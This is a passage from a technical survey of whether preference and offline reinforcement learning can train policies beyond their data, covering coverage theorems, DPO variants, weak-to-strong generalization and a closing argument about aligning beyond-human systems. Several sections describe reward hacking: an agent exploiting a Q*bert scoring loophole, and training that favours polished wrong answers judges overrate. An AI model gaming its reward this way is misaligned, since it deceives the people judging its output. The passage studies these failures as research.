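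### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

A policy can outperform its training data without learning from the reward. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained about 16,000 policies with five offline algorithms on data from D4RL and Meta-World, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. They replaced the true reward with zero, random numbers or its negative. On the hopper task, in which a simulated robot must move forward without falling, policies trained on the wrong rewards often scored much higher than both the policy that generated the data and a clone of that policy. Some even beat policies trained on the true reward.

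This happens because a hopper recording stops when the robot falls. A pessimistic algorithm has no data on what follows, so it assigns the lowest possible value to the fall. It then prefers actions that lead to long recorded stretches, and in most of the hopper data the longer runs also score higher. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the problem of maximising the reward it receives while staying within the data over the long run. If every policy that does this is nearly optimal under the true reward, training on a wrong reward still produces a nearly optimal policy. The proof also assumes that the data cover an optimal policy.

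Simple cloning doesn't have this preference. Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with a grid that contains a key and lava, where the recording stops if the agent touches the lava. Cloning copies the mixture of good and bad moves and fails. The pessimistic algorithm reaches the key under all three wrong rewards, because the trajectories that end there are the longest.

The effect disappears when staying close to the data does not guarantee doing well. All runs in the halfcheetah data last 1,000 steps, whether the simulated runner is fast or slow. In most of these cases, policies trained on wrong rewards at best matched the policy that generated the data or a clone of it. On a data set with scores from 0 to nearly 100, results got worse as the reward moved further from the true one. Pessimism kept the policy near the data here, but the policy needed a useful reward to do better than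 the data.

The wrong-reward runs are a useful control. If an algorithm scores 90 with the true reward and 85 with a reward of zero, at most 5 points of its score come from learning from the reward. Li and colleagues recommend reporting such runs alongside the usual scores. They also warn that if the recordings systematically favour unwanted behaviour, pessimism can preserve that behaviour even when the reward is correct.

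On Meta-World, behaviour cloning often beat offline algorithms trained on the true reward. Li and colleagues suggest that where their pessimistic algorithms did worse, the cause may be overfitting or optimisation errors over long tasks. A policy can therefore do worse than an imitator even if the objective doesn't limit its performance.

### Rewards learned from ranked demonstrations

Preference data can lead to a policy better than every demonstration. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) showed this with the T-REX method in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. For each of eight Atari games, they recorded 12 runs by partly trained agents and ranked them by true score. They then trained a neural network to assign a reward to each screen, applying the Bradley-Terry model to parts of runs so that higher-ranked runs received more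 total reward. A new agent trained on the learned reward for 50 million frames, without seeing the true score.

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) then removed the need for people to rank demonstrations in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*. Their method, D-REX, clones the demonstrator, has the clone take random actions increasingly often, and assumes that runs with more random actions are worse. They tested it on the seven Atari games below and two simulated robots, and it beat the best demonstration in eight of these nine tasks.

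| Game | T-REX: best demonstration | T-REX: learned | D-REX: best demonstration | D-REX: learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | – | – |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

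Each learned score is the average from the best of three training runs, which overstates how well both methods typically perform. On Q\*bert, D-REX found a known loophole that gives nearly unlimited points. T-REX found a repeatable trick that no demonstration contained, even though its learned reward predicted the true scores of unseen runs poorly. A high score therefore does not prove that the reward extrapolated well.

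T-REX needs rankings that are roughly right. In one robot task it tolerated errors in about 15% of pairs. When crowd workers compared the Atari runs, 63% to 88% of their rankings were correct, depending on the game, and T-REX beat the demonstrator in five of eight games. When novice human players gave the demonstrations and the rankings were correct, it beat the best player in three of five games.

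Neither method is pessimistic, and both agents gained new experience in the simulator while training, without new human judgements. The results show that a policy trained on a fixed set of judgements can do better than the best behaviour judged, but not that an algorithm that must also stay near the recorded behaviour would do as well.

Brown, Goo and Niekum give a sufficient condition for beating the demonstrator. Their estimated reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. The true reward differs from it by at most $\eta$ in any state, and $\gamma$ is the factor by which each later step counts less. For the learned policy $\hat\pi$ and the optimal policy $\pi^\star$,

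$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\epsilon_\Phi+\frac{2\eta}{1-\gamma}.$$

The term $\epsilon_\Phi$ is the largest difference between the two policies in the discounted total of any feature. It limits how much worse the learned policy can be under the estimated reward. Errors in that reward can add up to $\eta/(1-\gamma)$ for each policy, which gives the factor of 2. If the demonstrator falls short of the optimum by more than the right-hand side, the learned policy must be better than the demonstrator.

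With $\gamma=0.99$, $\eta=0.01$ and $\epsilon_\Phi=1$, the bound is 3, so the learned policy is guaranteed to outperform a demonstrator 5 below the optimum. With $\eta=0.1$ the bound is 21, and the theorem no longer guarantees an improvement, although one may still occur. The condition is harder to meet when the demonstrator is good. It also requires a limit on reward errors in every state, including those that no demonstration visited, and the demonstrations alone cannot establish one.

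*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), which proposes a competing method, points to the same dependence. It argues that more noise may not always mean worse performance in complex tasks, and that both T-REX and D-REX optimise a fixed learned reward and can run into trouble in states absent from the demonstrations. In Hero, for example, the best demonstration scored 13,235 and the policy trained by T-REX scored zero.

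### Chess models that outplay the players in their data

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to play chess without any reward, and some became stronger than the players they learned from. Each network learned to predict the next move in online games between humans rated below a chosen limit. The networks with limits of 1000 and 1300 reached ratings of roughly 1450 to 1500, but the network with a limit of 1500 did not exceed it.

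The improvement depended on temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours its most likely moves. At temperature 1, the model reproduces the mixture of moves people made. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their idealised setting, this mixture can never outperform the best player. Near temperature 0, the model always gives the most likely move, which acts like a majority vote.

Suppose three players contribute equally to the data. Each always finds the best move in a different third of positions and picks at random among ten legal moves in the rest, so each plays the best move 40% of the time. In any position, one player always plays the best move and the other two each play it 10% of the time, so the best move has a 40% probability and every other move has about 7%. A model that always picks the most likely move therefore plays the best move in every position, though one of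 the players already knew each of those moves.

Voting cannot correct a mistake that most players share. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this kind of limit explains the result for players below 1500, whose moves varied less than those in the two lower-rated sets. For the network limited to 1000, low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, with much larger gains in a few positions. The ratings came from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, so the comparison with the human players is indirect. Zhang and colleagues also say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond those of human experts.

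### Three causes of improvement over the data

These experiments produce better scores through recombination, noise reduction and reward extrapolation. The causes matter because they differ in what the data can certify.

| Cause | Example | Coverage of the improved policy |
|---|---|---|
| Recombining covered behaviour | Two good routes from different runs | Ratio of 2 for each choice, although the whole run is unseen |
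| Averaging out noise | The likeliest move among three players' choices | Ratio of 2.5 for the best move |
| Extrapolating the reward | Breakout play that reaches screens beyond the demonstrations | No finite probability ratio for the unseen screens |

A guarantee for recombination can exceed the best recorded score because it adds up evidence about separate choices. The survival effect also relies on covered behaviour, since the pessimistic policy selects and continues behaviour already in the data, even without a useful reward. Averaging out noise does too, and the most common choice has a low coverage coefficient by definition. Showing that the most common choice is the best one still requires a reward or an assumption that errors differ between people. In chess, most positions after the opening occur only once in the data, so the network must generalize before it can combine the players'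 choices.

Only extrapolation goes outside density coverage, the kind measured by probability ratios. A theorem can guarantee a minimum reward there if it assumes that reward depends on known features, as in the earlier example of an answer with both a source and an example. Without such an assumption, the demonstrations give no way to tell the sevenfold gain in Breakout from the zero in Hero. Pessimism would probably have avoided the failure in Hero, but strict pessimism about unseen screens would also have prevented the gain in Breakout. The bandit simulations of Xiao and colleagues showed the same trade-off, with pessimism losing when the best option had very few ratings.

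## Experiments with language models

The true reward of a summary or a chat answer cannot be measured directly, so experiments with language models rely on judges. A judge, usually another language model, picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the trained model's response to that of a fixed opponent. It measures improvement over that opponent only, so its relevance to a theorem about comparators depends on which opponent is used.

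### χPO and DPO on summaries

Huang and colleagues tested χPO on TL;DR, a data set of people's preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. The reference policy was a Pythia model with one billion weights, already trained on example summaries. GPT-4o compared the trained models' summaries with a baseline. The table gives win rates in per cent, with standard errors over three runs. An epoch is one pass through the data.

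| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

In the first row, which is a standard setting for DPO, DPO and χPO perform equally well within the error. DPO collapses with longer training or a weaker penalty, while χPO loses at most a few points in most settings. So pessimism made the results much less sensitive to bad settings but hardly improved the best result.

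The table also gives some evidence about ceilings. Cutting β from 0.05 to 0.005 raises χPO's cap on probability ratios about tenfold. If the cap had been limiting the model, the smaller β should have helped, but after one epoch the win rate was six points lower. Errors in what the model learned from the comparisons seem to have mattered more than the cap. This evidence is weak because β also changes how fast training moves the policy.

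If a run like this has 100,000 comparisons, and the reward range and $V_{\max}$ are both 1, the error term $s$ in the χPO theorem is about 2,500. This uses the same crude count of possible networks as before. The theorem then guarantees that the trained model scores at most about 7,500 below the reference policy. Every policy meets this guarantee, because the rewards of any two responses differ by at most 1.

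### An ensemble for data from unknown models

The χPO theorem assumes that the reference policy generated the compared responses. In UltraFeedback, a widely used data set, a pool of language models that included GPT-4 generated them, and GPT-4's probabilities for its responses are not public. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) proposes a pessimistic method, PEPO, that does not need these probabilities.

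PEPO splits the comparisons into $L$ separate parts and trains one model on each with a slightly modified DPO objective. The models share one frozen network and differ only in a small set of added weights, so storing several takes little memory. To answer a prompt, PEPO corrects the models' probabilities to put them on a common scale, gives each response the lowest of its corrected probabilities, and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If three models give a response corrected probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, its probability before rescaling is 0.1. Models trained on different comparisons tend to disagree where the evidence is thin, so their disagreement serves as a margin of error.

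The accompanying theorem requires coverage of only the one comparator, measured against whatever produced the data. But it treats every prompt and response separately, without generalizing between them, and the error grows with the number of possible responses. It also requires at least $\tfrac72\ln(|\mathcal X||\mathcal A|^2/\delta)$ models, where $|\mathcal X|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of prompts and responses. For responses of 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, that is more than 6,000 models. The experiments used two to four, so the guarantee does not apply to them, though they do test the idea of taking the worst case over an ensemble.

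Barla and colleagues trained models with 7, 8 and 34 billion weights on UltraFeedback. They used a 70-billion-weight Llama model to judge the trained models' answers to 805 prompts from the AlpacaEval2 benchmark against those of the starting model. DPO's win rate rose for the first few epochs and then fell sharply, while PEPO's rose and stayed high when the ensemble was large enough. Enlarging the ensemble further hurt the two 7B models, because each ensemble member was then trained on less data. The next table compares PEPO with χPO and with a version of DPO that adds a term for imitating the data.

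| Starting model | PEPO | χPO | DPO plus imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The standard errors of 1.2 to 1.6 points reflect only variation between prompts, since each method ran with a single random seed. Each figure also comes from the method's best epoch, chosen by the same win rate, which biases all three upward. A developer without the judge could not identify that epoch. Barla and colleagues found that the usual substitute, stopping DPO when its loss on held-out comparisons is lowest, selects a worse model.

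PEPO's exact rule samples a response from one model and keeps it only if the others also give it high probability. As training went on, the models agreed less and less, and the acceptance rate fell towards zero. Barla and colleagues tried a milder rule, the average of the models' probabilities minus $\eta$ times their standard deviation. The proof requires $\eta=\sqrt{L-1}$, about 1.4 for three models, but a value of about 0.1 worked better in practice.

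The other result comes from a test with three possible responses, in which the source of the data gave the best response 93% of the time and the reference policy gave it 0.025% of the time. χPO failed because it penalises distance from the reference policy, and so treated the best-documented response in the data as the least certain. The failure doesn't depend on noise in the data, because with the stated reward gap of 0.5 and β of 0.001, the cap on probability ratios limits the best response to a probability of about 12% even if the fitted reward is perfect. PEPO found the best response once the data set was large enough. χPO also worked when the reference policy matched the source of the data.

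### Penalties that are too weak and too strong

Gupta and colleagues tested their pessimistic methods on summarising documents and on training a helpful assistant. Gemini 1.5 Flash judged the trained policies' outputs against those of the reference policy. Their main method, P3O, sets the policy against a second player that adjusts the learned preferences, within what the data allow, to make the policy look bad. A simpler version, PRPO, does the same with a reward model.

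Every method was tuned for its best evaluation result. DPO and REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, needed a strong KL penalty to avoid overoptimization and then levelled off at lower win rates than P3O and PRPO, whose quality did not fall with further training. On summaries, a method that used learned preferences without pessimism also levelled off below P3O and PRPO. As an assistant, it matched them, but its answers were much longer and odder.

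Their explanation is that KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved, but not how informative the data are about the region it has moved to. A weak KL penalty permits overoptimization in regions without data, while a strong one also blocks improvement that the data support. In this experiment, better-targeted pessimism raised the performance that training reached.

This explains how Huang and colleagues can call the KL penalty too weak while Wang and Ge (2026), in *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences*, call it too conservative because it keeps the model close to mediocre data. Wang and Ge take this criticism from earlier work on offline learning and base their method on it. The method, which trains a model to reply to hotel reviews, replaces the penalty with a support constraint. This constraint does not cap probability ratios, so the model can make any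 response much more likely if the data source could plausibly have produced it.

They report a 17.0% improvement over the best alternative on an automatic measure and a 71.8% win rate when people assessed the replies overall. These two figures reflect the combined effect of four changes: a looser constraint, extra facts in the prompts, preference pairs that GPT-4 helped to construct, and an ordering of the pairs from easy to hard. They therefore don't show how much the looser constraint contributed.

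### The comparison that would test the theorems

Huang and colleagues and Barla and colleagues do not compute a lower bound on the performance of their trained models or compare them with the best policy that the data cover. The main results of Gupta and colleagues and of Wang and Ge are also win rates. When the reference policy wrote the responses, the data cover it perfectly, but it is the least demanding comparator available.

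We can easily build a better comparison policy by sampling $k$ responses from the reference policy and having the judge pick the best. If the judge never ties, this policy has a coverage coefficient of $k^2/(2k-1)$, which is about 2.3 for $k=4$, 5.3 for $k=10$ and 50 for $k=100$. If a model trained on judgements of the reference policy's responses beat the best-of-100 policy, its shortfall relative to a fairly well covered policy would be negative. If it lost to the best-of-4 policy, it would have missed an improvement that a modest amount of data can support.

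Testing the finished model can also give a lower bound on its performance. PEPO had a win rate of 76.1% on 805 prompts. If the prompts are a random sample of those that matter, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 99% lower bound of about 71%, or slightly less after allowing for the choice of the best epoch. This bound covers only the judge's preferences, but it is far more informative than one thousands of points below the reference policy. It does not contradict the offline theorems' limit on what can be proven from the original data, because it uses new judgements of the trained model's own responses.

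### A model far outside the coverage

Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, considered whether good coverage is realistic for language models. They cite a figure in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022), which they interpret as showing that the average probability ratio between the model in training and the starting model exceeded $e^{25}$, about $7\times10^{10}$.

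Suppose a developer has $10^5$ comparisons of the starting model's responses and uses this trained model as the comparator. The error term $\sqrt{C/n}$ is then about 850, before constants, on a reward scale of order one. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about $7\times10^{12}$ comparisons.

Bai and colleagues track the KL divergence from the starting model, which is an average of logarithms of ratios, so the 25 is probably an average logarithm. The coverage coefficient is still at least $e^{25}$ on either definition, because the average of a set of ratios is never smaller than the exponential of their average logarithm.

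Yet crowd workers preferred the RLHF models in that paper to earlier models trained without RLHF. People can therefore prefer a model even when the theorem gives no useful lower bound on performance relative to that model. In this real training run, the theorem limited what could be proven without limiting what training produced.

This is not a clean test of pessimistic offline training, because the reinforcement learning used the fitted reward without a pessimistic correction, and part of the project retrained the models about once a week on fresh human judgements. For those models, coverage should not be measured relative to the starting model, since later comparisons included responses from models much closer to the final one. The paper reports that the fitted reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. The ceiling $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ derived earlier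 grows in the same way, and at a divergence of 25 it would allow an improvement of about $7\sigma$.

Slight changes of tone over a long answer are enough to produce a ratio of $e^{25}$. If a response has 250 tokens (words or pieces of words) and each is about 10% more likely under the trained model than under the starting one, the ratio for the whole response is $e^{25}$. Ye and colleagues also report an average KL divergence of 456.4 between two sizes of Google's Gemma chat models over 15,000 prompts, which corresponds to a coefficient of at least $10^{198}$.

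Ye and colleagues infer from these numbers that the coverage coefficient in their own theorem "probably explodes", and that learning the optimal policy from a fixed data set is therefore unlikely. This inference is weaker than it sounds, because their coefficient, like that of Zhan and colleagues, depends on the class of candidate functions and can be small even when a probability ratio is large. If the candidates respond to tone and content rather than to exact wording, the data may cover the comparator well. Neither measurement tests how real reward models extrapolate. At most, the large ratios show that a guarantee based on probability ratios alone will be empty.

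### Weaker penalties and fresh judgements

In the same paper, Ye and colleagues tested how much a penalty limits a real model. They trained Zephyr, a model with 7 billion weights, on prompts from UltraFeedback, using a learned preference model in place of human raters. The offline method was IPO, which is similar to DPO but uses a squared loss. They varied the strength of its KL penalty and compared the results on 3,000 held-out prompts.

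| Penalty strength | Win rate against the starting model | Win rate against strength 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 87.9% | 76.9% |
| 0.5 | 79.5% | 63.2% |
| 1.0 | 71.0% | 50% |

The model improved as the penalty got weaker, down to the weakest one tested, so an even weaker penalty might have done better. A limit imposed by the training objective would produce this pattern. But a model can collapse when the penalty is too weak for the data, as DPO did on TL;DR.

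An online version ran for three rounds. Each round collected comparisons between the current model's responses and the best of four such responses, retrained the preference model on all comparisons so far, and trained the policy again from the starting model. The resulting model beat the best offline IPO model on 78% of the held-out prompts. On AlpacaEval2, with a version of GPT-4 as both opponent and judge, it won 17.67% of the time, compared with 9.36% for offline IPO, 9.33% for offline DPO and 4.63% for the starting model.

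So the offline models had not reached the limit of what the network could do. The online method had both more judgements and more relevant ones, and the experiment cannot show how much each contributed to its advantage. The experiment also does not establish a ceiling for offline training, because a better offline algorithm might have closed part of the gap with the original comparisons.

### Models that beat their human sources

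In an early experiment on the same TL;DR task, a language model outdid the human text it learned from. In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reward model on tens of thousands of human comparisons between summaries and then trained a policy against it. Human judges preferred the summaries of a policy with 1.3 billion weights to the human-written reference summaries about 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a supervised model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate reference summaries.

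The human references were among the summaries that people compared during training, so they are a comparator with some coverage in the data. A 61% win rate against them means that the model outperformed this comparator, by about 0.45 on the Bradley-Terry scale if a single reward gap explains the rate.

The references were a modest standard, however, because the Reddit posters had written them casually. The model's summaries were also longer, which explains part of the preference for them. Stiennon and colleagues collected their comparisons in batches from successive policies, so the training was not purely offline, and its KL penalty had no coverage guarantee. When they optimized a policy further against a reward model, human preference for its summaries rose at first and then fell well below its starting point. Training on human judgements therefore produced better summaries than the references,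 but only while the reward model stayed accurate.

### Strong students of weak supervisors

Recognising a better summary is easier than writing one, which is why judges can train a model past the writers. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied a harder case in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), where the supervisor's own labels are often wrong. They trained a small model on a task, used it to label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They measured success as the share of the performance gap recovered,

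$$\text{share}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}},$$

where the ceiling is the large model's performance when it learns from correct labels.

The student usually beat its supervisor. With an extra term that rewarded confidence in its own answers, GPT-4 supervised by a model at the level of GPT-2 came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. Results were much weaker for reward modelling, where the model predicts which of two answers people prefer. The student typically recovered around 10% of the gap between its supervisor and the ceiling, and rarely more than 20%. If the supervisor predicts 60% of preferences correctly and the ceiling is 75%, recovering 10% of the gap brings the student to 61.5%. Offline RLHF depends on reward modelling, so the stronger results on language tasks should not be assumed to apply to it.

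Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) give a theorem about the size of the gain in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Let $f$ be the true function, $w$ the supervisor's predictions and $s$ the student's, and let $\|\cdot\|$ be the root-mean-square difference over the inputs. The student picks the function in its class that is closest to $w$. If the class contains $f$ and also contains every average of two of its members, then

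$$\|f-s\|^2\;\le\;\|f-w\|^2-\|s-w\|^2.$$

Since $s$ is the point of the class nearest to $w$, the angle at $s$ between $w$ and any other member of the class, including $f$, is at least a right angle. The inequality then follows from Pythagoras's theorem, extended to obtuse angles. The student's squared error is smaller than the supervisor's by at least the squared disagreement between them. We can measure that disagreement without knowing the truth, so the available data are enough to compute a lower bound on the gain.

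The triangle inequality gives the matching ceiling on the student's improvement over its supervisor, $\|f-s\|\ge\|f-w\|-\|s-w\|$. If the supervisor's error is 1 and the student disagrees with it by 0.6, the student's error lies between 0.4 and 0.8. A student that copies its supervisor perfectly does not improve on it. The floor and the ceiling both depend on the size of this disagreement, whereas the RLHF theorems do not give a floor and a ceiling that depend on the same quantity.

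The floor depends on realizability, the assumption that the student's model class contains the true function. It also applies to average prediction error, so a few large overestimates can still ruin a policy trained against a student reward model.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev et al., 2025) proves that a student can outperform its weaker supervisor even when both are simple networks with a random, fixed first layer and the student just has many more units. Training has to stop early, before the student also learns the supervisor's mistakes. The paper also proves limits on how large the gain can be in this model. Like the earlier inequality, these results cover particular classes of learner and set no general limit for large language models.

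### Mathematics and code

Much of the training behind the systems that achieved beyond-human results in mathematics and coding in 2026 used feedback from programs, which can compare a final answer with the known one, run code against tests or check a formal proof line by line. These results are therefore weaker evidence against a cap at the level of human data than they appear. Barla and colleagues distinguish their offline setting from this kind of training, in which algorithms such as GRPO generate responses from the current model and receive a reward for each.

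This setting lacks the two conditions that make the offline theorems restrictive. The learner can obtain the reward of any response it produces, so no region is permanently without data, and the reward does not come from a model fitted to a limited set of human choices. Training can then move a policy as far from the starting model as the rewards favour. The policy's success is not evidence that the coverage bounds are loose, because they do not apply to this setting. Nor does it show whether pessimistic training on a fixed set of judgements would have reached the same level.

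Certification is also different when a program can check the answers. If a model solves 700 of 1,000 fresh problems drawn at random, and the checker is reliable, its success rate on such problems is at least 65% with 99% confidence, however far the model is from the reference policy. The checker doesn't need information about how the model found a solution, and it can verify a proof that no person had thought of. No such program exists for an essay, a medical plan or an argument about policy, so fresh judgements have to come from people or from models trained on people's preferences.

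## The argument about aligning beyond-human systems

When no program can check an answer and people have to judge it, the coverage theorems seem to support a bleak conclusion about systems that outperform people:

1. Offline guarantees reach only policies that the data cover.
2. Human preference data do not cover beyond-human behaviour.
3. So preference training cannot align beyond-human systems.

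Aligning a system here means training it so that its responses are good by the standards of the people it serves.

The claim about guarantees is true of comparators but not of the trained model. A useful lower bound on the trained model's quality requires a comparator that the data cover, but the data need not cover the trained model itself. Huang and colleagues note that single-policy coverage also guarantees a learned policy "never much worse" than the reference policy, however far training moves it. If such training produced a model that drafted contracts better than any lawyer, its drafts would still be guaranteed to be not much worse than the starting model's. That would be useful to a developer who fears that training has ruined the model, but not to someone who wants proof that the drafts are better than a lawyer's.

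The conclusion would not follow even if both premises were true, because the theorems give lower bounds on performance, and showing that training cannot succeed requires an upper bound. Some training objectives impose upper bounds, but these are relative to a reference policy that the developer can replace. Getting from "not guaranteed" to "not possible" would require the further premise that training succeeds only where someone could have proved beforehand that it would. The winning gamble in the two-world example and T-REX's gains on Breakout are counterexamples to that premise.

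### Good coverage with unreliable judges

Human preference data can cover beyond-human behaviour, because people judge the responses but models usually write them. If the model that generated the data gives beyond-human answers to some kind of question half the time, a policy that gives only those answers, in the same proportions, has a coverage coefficient of 2. The claim that the data do not cover beyond-human behaviour becomes less true as models improve.

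A theorem with a coefficient of 2 gives a strong guarantee, but the guarantee concerns the reward behind the judges' choices. Call that reward $v$, and let $q$ be the quality that people would assign to a response if they fully understood it. Write $e(\pi)$ for the average of $|v-q|$ over the responses of a policy $\pi$. Then for any comparator $\pi^\star$,

$$J_q(\pi^\star)-J_q(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\big[J_v(\pi^\star)-J_v(\hat\pi)\big]+e(\pi^\star)+e(\hat\pi),$$

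because switching from $q$ to $v$ changes a policy's average by at most $e$. The coverage theorems bound the bracket, which shrinks as the data grow. They do not bound the other two terms, and more judgements from the same people leave both unchanged.

Suppose a model gives three kinds of answer to a hard technical question, each a third of the time.

| Answer | Quality $q$ | Judges' reward $v$ |
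|---|---|---|
| Routine and correct | 1 | 1 |
| Better, but unfamiliar to the judges | 3 | 0 |
| Polished and wrong | −1 | 2 |

No policy has a coverage coefficient above 3 here, so coverage is excellent. With enough comparisons, training settles on the polished wrong answer. The trained model scores 1 higher than the starting model under the judges' reward, and a developer could prove nearly all of that improvement, but its actual quality is 2 lower.

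Judges who are merely unsure do much less damage than judges who make systematic errors. If unsure judges pick the better of two answers 55% of the time instead of 73%, the algorithm still identifies the better answer, but it needs roughly 25 times as many comparisons. Training makes systematic errors matter more because it searches for the responses with the highest $v$, which include the ones that judges overrate most.

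### Silver and Sutton's ceiling, and Karpathy's

Researchers who claim that training with human feedback has a ceiling rely largely on this weakness in the judges. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, object to "human prejudgement", in which an expert decides whether an agent's action is good before anyone has seen its consequences. They write that relying on this "usually leads to an impenetrable ceiling on the agent's performance", because the agent cannot discover strategies that the rater underrates. They want agents to learn instead from grounded rewards, which come from the consequences themselves. Their example is AlphaProof, which started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a system that checks proofs.

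According to rustj's *The Shape of the Ask*, Silver repeated in an April 2026 WIRED interview his view that dependence on human data fundamentally limits language models.

In *RLHF is just barely RL* (2024), AI researcher Andrej Karpathy imagines training AlphaGo with RLHF. People would compare perhaps 100,000 pairs of board positions, a reward model would learn to imitate their impressions, and the program would learn to play towards positions that look good. He argues that this would fail, partly because impressions of a position are a poor substitute for winning. The program would also soon find positions unlike any in the reward model's training data that score highly by accident, a problem he considers "much worse". Language models do the same, he writes, and may end up answering prompts with "The the the the the the". Developers therefore stop RLHF after a few hundred or a few thousand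 steps.

Only the first of Karpathy's reasons concerns the judge. The second is overoptimization, a coverage problem that pessimistic algorithms address directly. A pessimistic learner would discount the strange positions because nobody had judged anything like them. It would then play towards positions its judges actually like, and Karpathy's first objection would still apply.

After Karpathy made this criticism, language models were trained at scale on rewards computed by programs. This arguably answers his complaint that no one had achieved "actual" reinforcement learning in an open domain, at least for mathematics and code. He has since become sceptical of reinforcement learning itself as a way to train language models, according to The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's bearish on reinforcement learning*.

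Silver and Sutton give a weaker and a stronger version of their ceiling. In the passage on prejudgement, the ceiling is what the rater can appreciate. Later they write that agents trained on human feedback "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge", which is too strong because people often recognise an answer they could not have produced. Karpathy makes this point in defence of RLHF, noting that an average labeller would struggle to write a good poem about paperclips but can pick a good one from several. The summaries that human judges preferred to the human-written references are a measured example.

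However, a ceiling at what judges can recognise does limit what training can produce. In the example of the three answers, a policy that perfectly maximises the judges' reward has a quality of −1 when 3 was available. Neither better coverage nor online training would reduce this loss, because fresh judgements from the same people would contain the same errors. One can therefore accept everything Silver and Sutton write about prejudgement and still read the coverage theorems only as limits on what can be proven.

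Silver and Sutton's remedy is often to keep the human judge but wait for the outcome before asking for a judgement. They suggest asking people whether a cake was tasty instead of asking an expert to assess the recipe. The same change would help Karpathy's Go program. Labellers comparing finished games would only have to count the score, so they would choose correctly even when the players were far stronger than they are. A patient can likewise report after a month whether a treatment helped. This works less well when the outcome takes years or is irreversible, and Silver and Sutton note that a new drug needs real trials, which take time.

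They also admit that agents pursuing long-term goals on their own give people fewer opportunities to intervene, and that agents that stop reasoning in human terms may be harder to interpret. They reply that when people notice trouble, they can correct a bad reward step by step, though with "no guarantee of perfect alignment". Learning from consequences can therefore raise the limit on what an agent can do while making it harder to certify how the agent will behave.

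### Why an unproven success may not be enough

A better version of the pessimistic argument does not claim that training must fail:

1. People should deploy a powerful system only when they have good evidence that it is safe.
2. For beyond-human tasks, offline preference data do not provide that evidence.
3. So offline preference training alone does not justify deploying a beyond-human system, however good the system happens to be.

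This version of the argument needs only a limit on what can be proven, so it holds even if the data don't limit what training can produce. Suppose a company releases a new system only if it can prove that the system is no worse than the current one. It won't release a candidate that is actually 0.9 better if the provable lower bound on its performance is 2 below the current system. The data then keep people from using a better system that training has produced.

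The requirement for evidence is more convincing when the stakes are higher. A company that summarises forum posts can release a new model, read the complaints and go back to the old one. For a system that runs a power grid, or one that could copy itself to other computers, the first serious failure might be impossible to reverse. The argument does not apply to ordinary uses of preference training.

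### Vacuous bounds and held-out tests

The theory of deep learning suggests a reply to the claim that there is no evidence. For a classifier chosen from a class of $|H|$ possible classifiers using $n$ training examples, a standard bound puts the error rate on new examples at no more than the training error plus

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln|H|+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. A network with a billion 16-bit weights, trained on a million images, gets a value of about 74 for this term. Error rates cannot exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous. Yet large networks often classify new images accurately. The bound is so weak because it has to hold for every setting of the weights, including settings that memorise the training images and fail on everything else. The same crude count of possible networks gave the empty floor for a summarization model, so an empty floor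 is poor evidence that the model is bad.

The reply is correct but incomplete. People trust image classifiers because of held-out tests, not because of such bounds. These tests give the same kind of lower bound on accuracy as fresh mathematics problems marked by a program. A network that labels 95% of 10,000 fresh images correctly has a true accuracy of at least 93.5% with 99% confidence, whatever its size.

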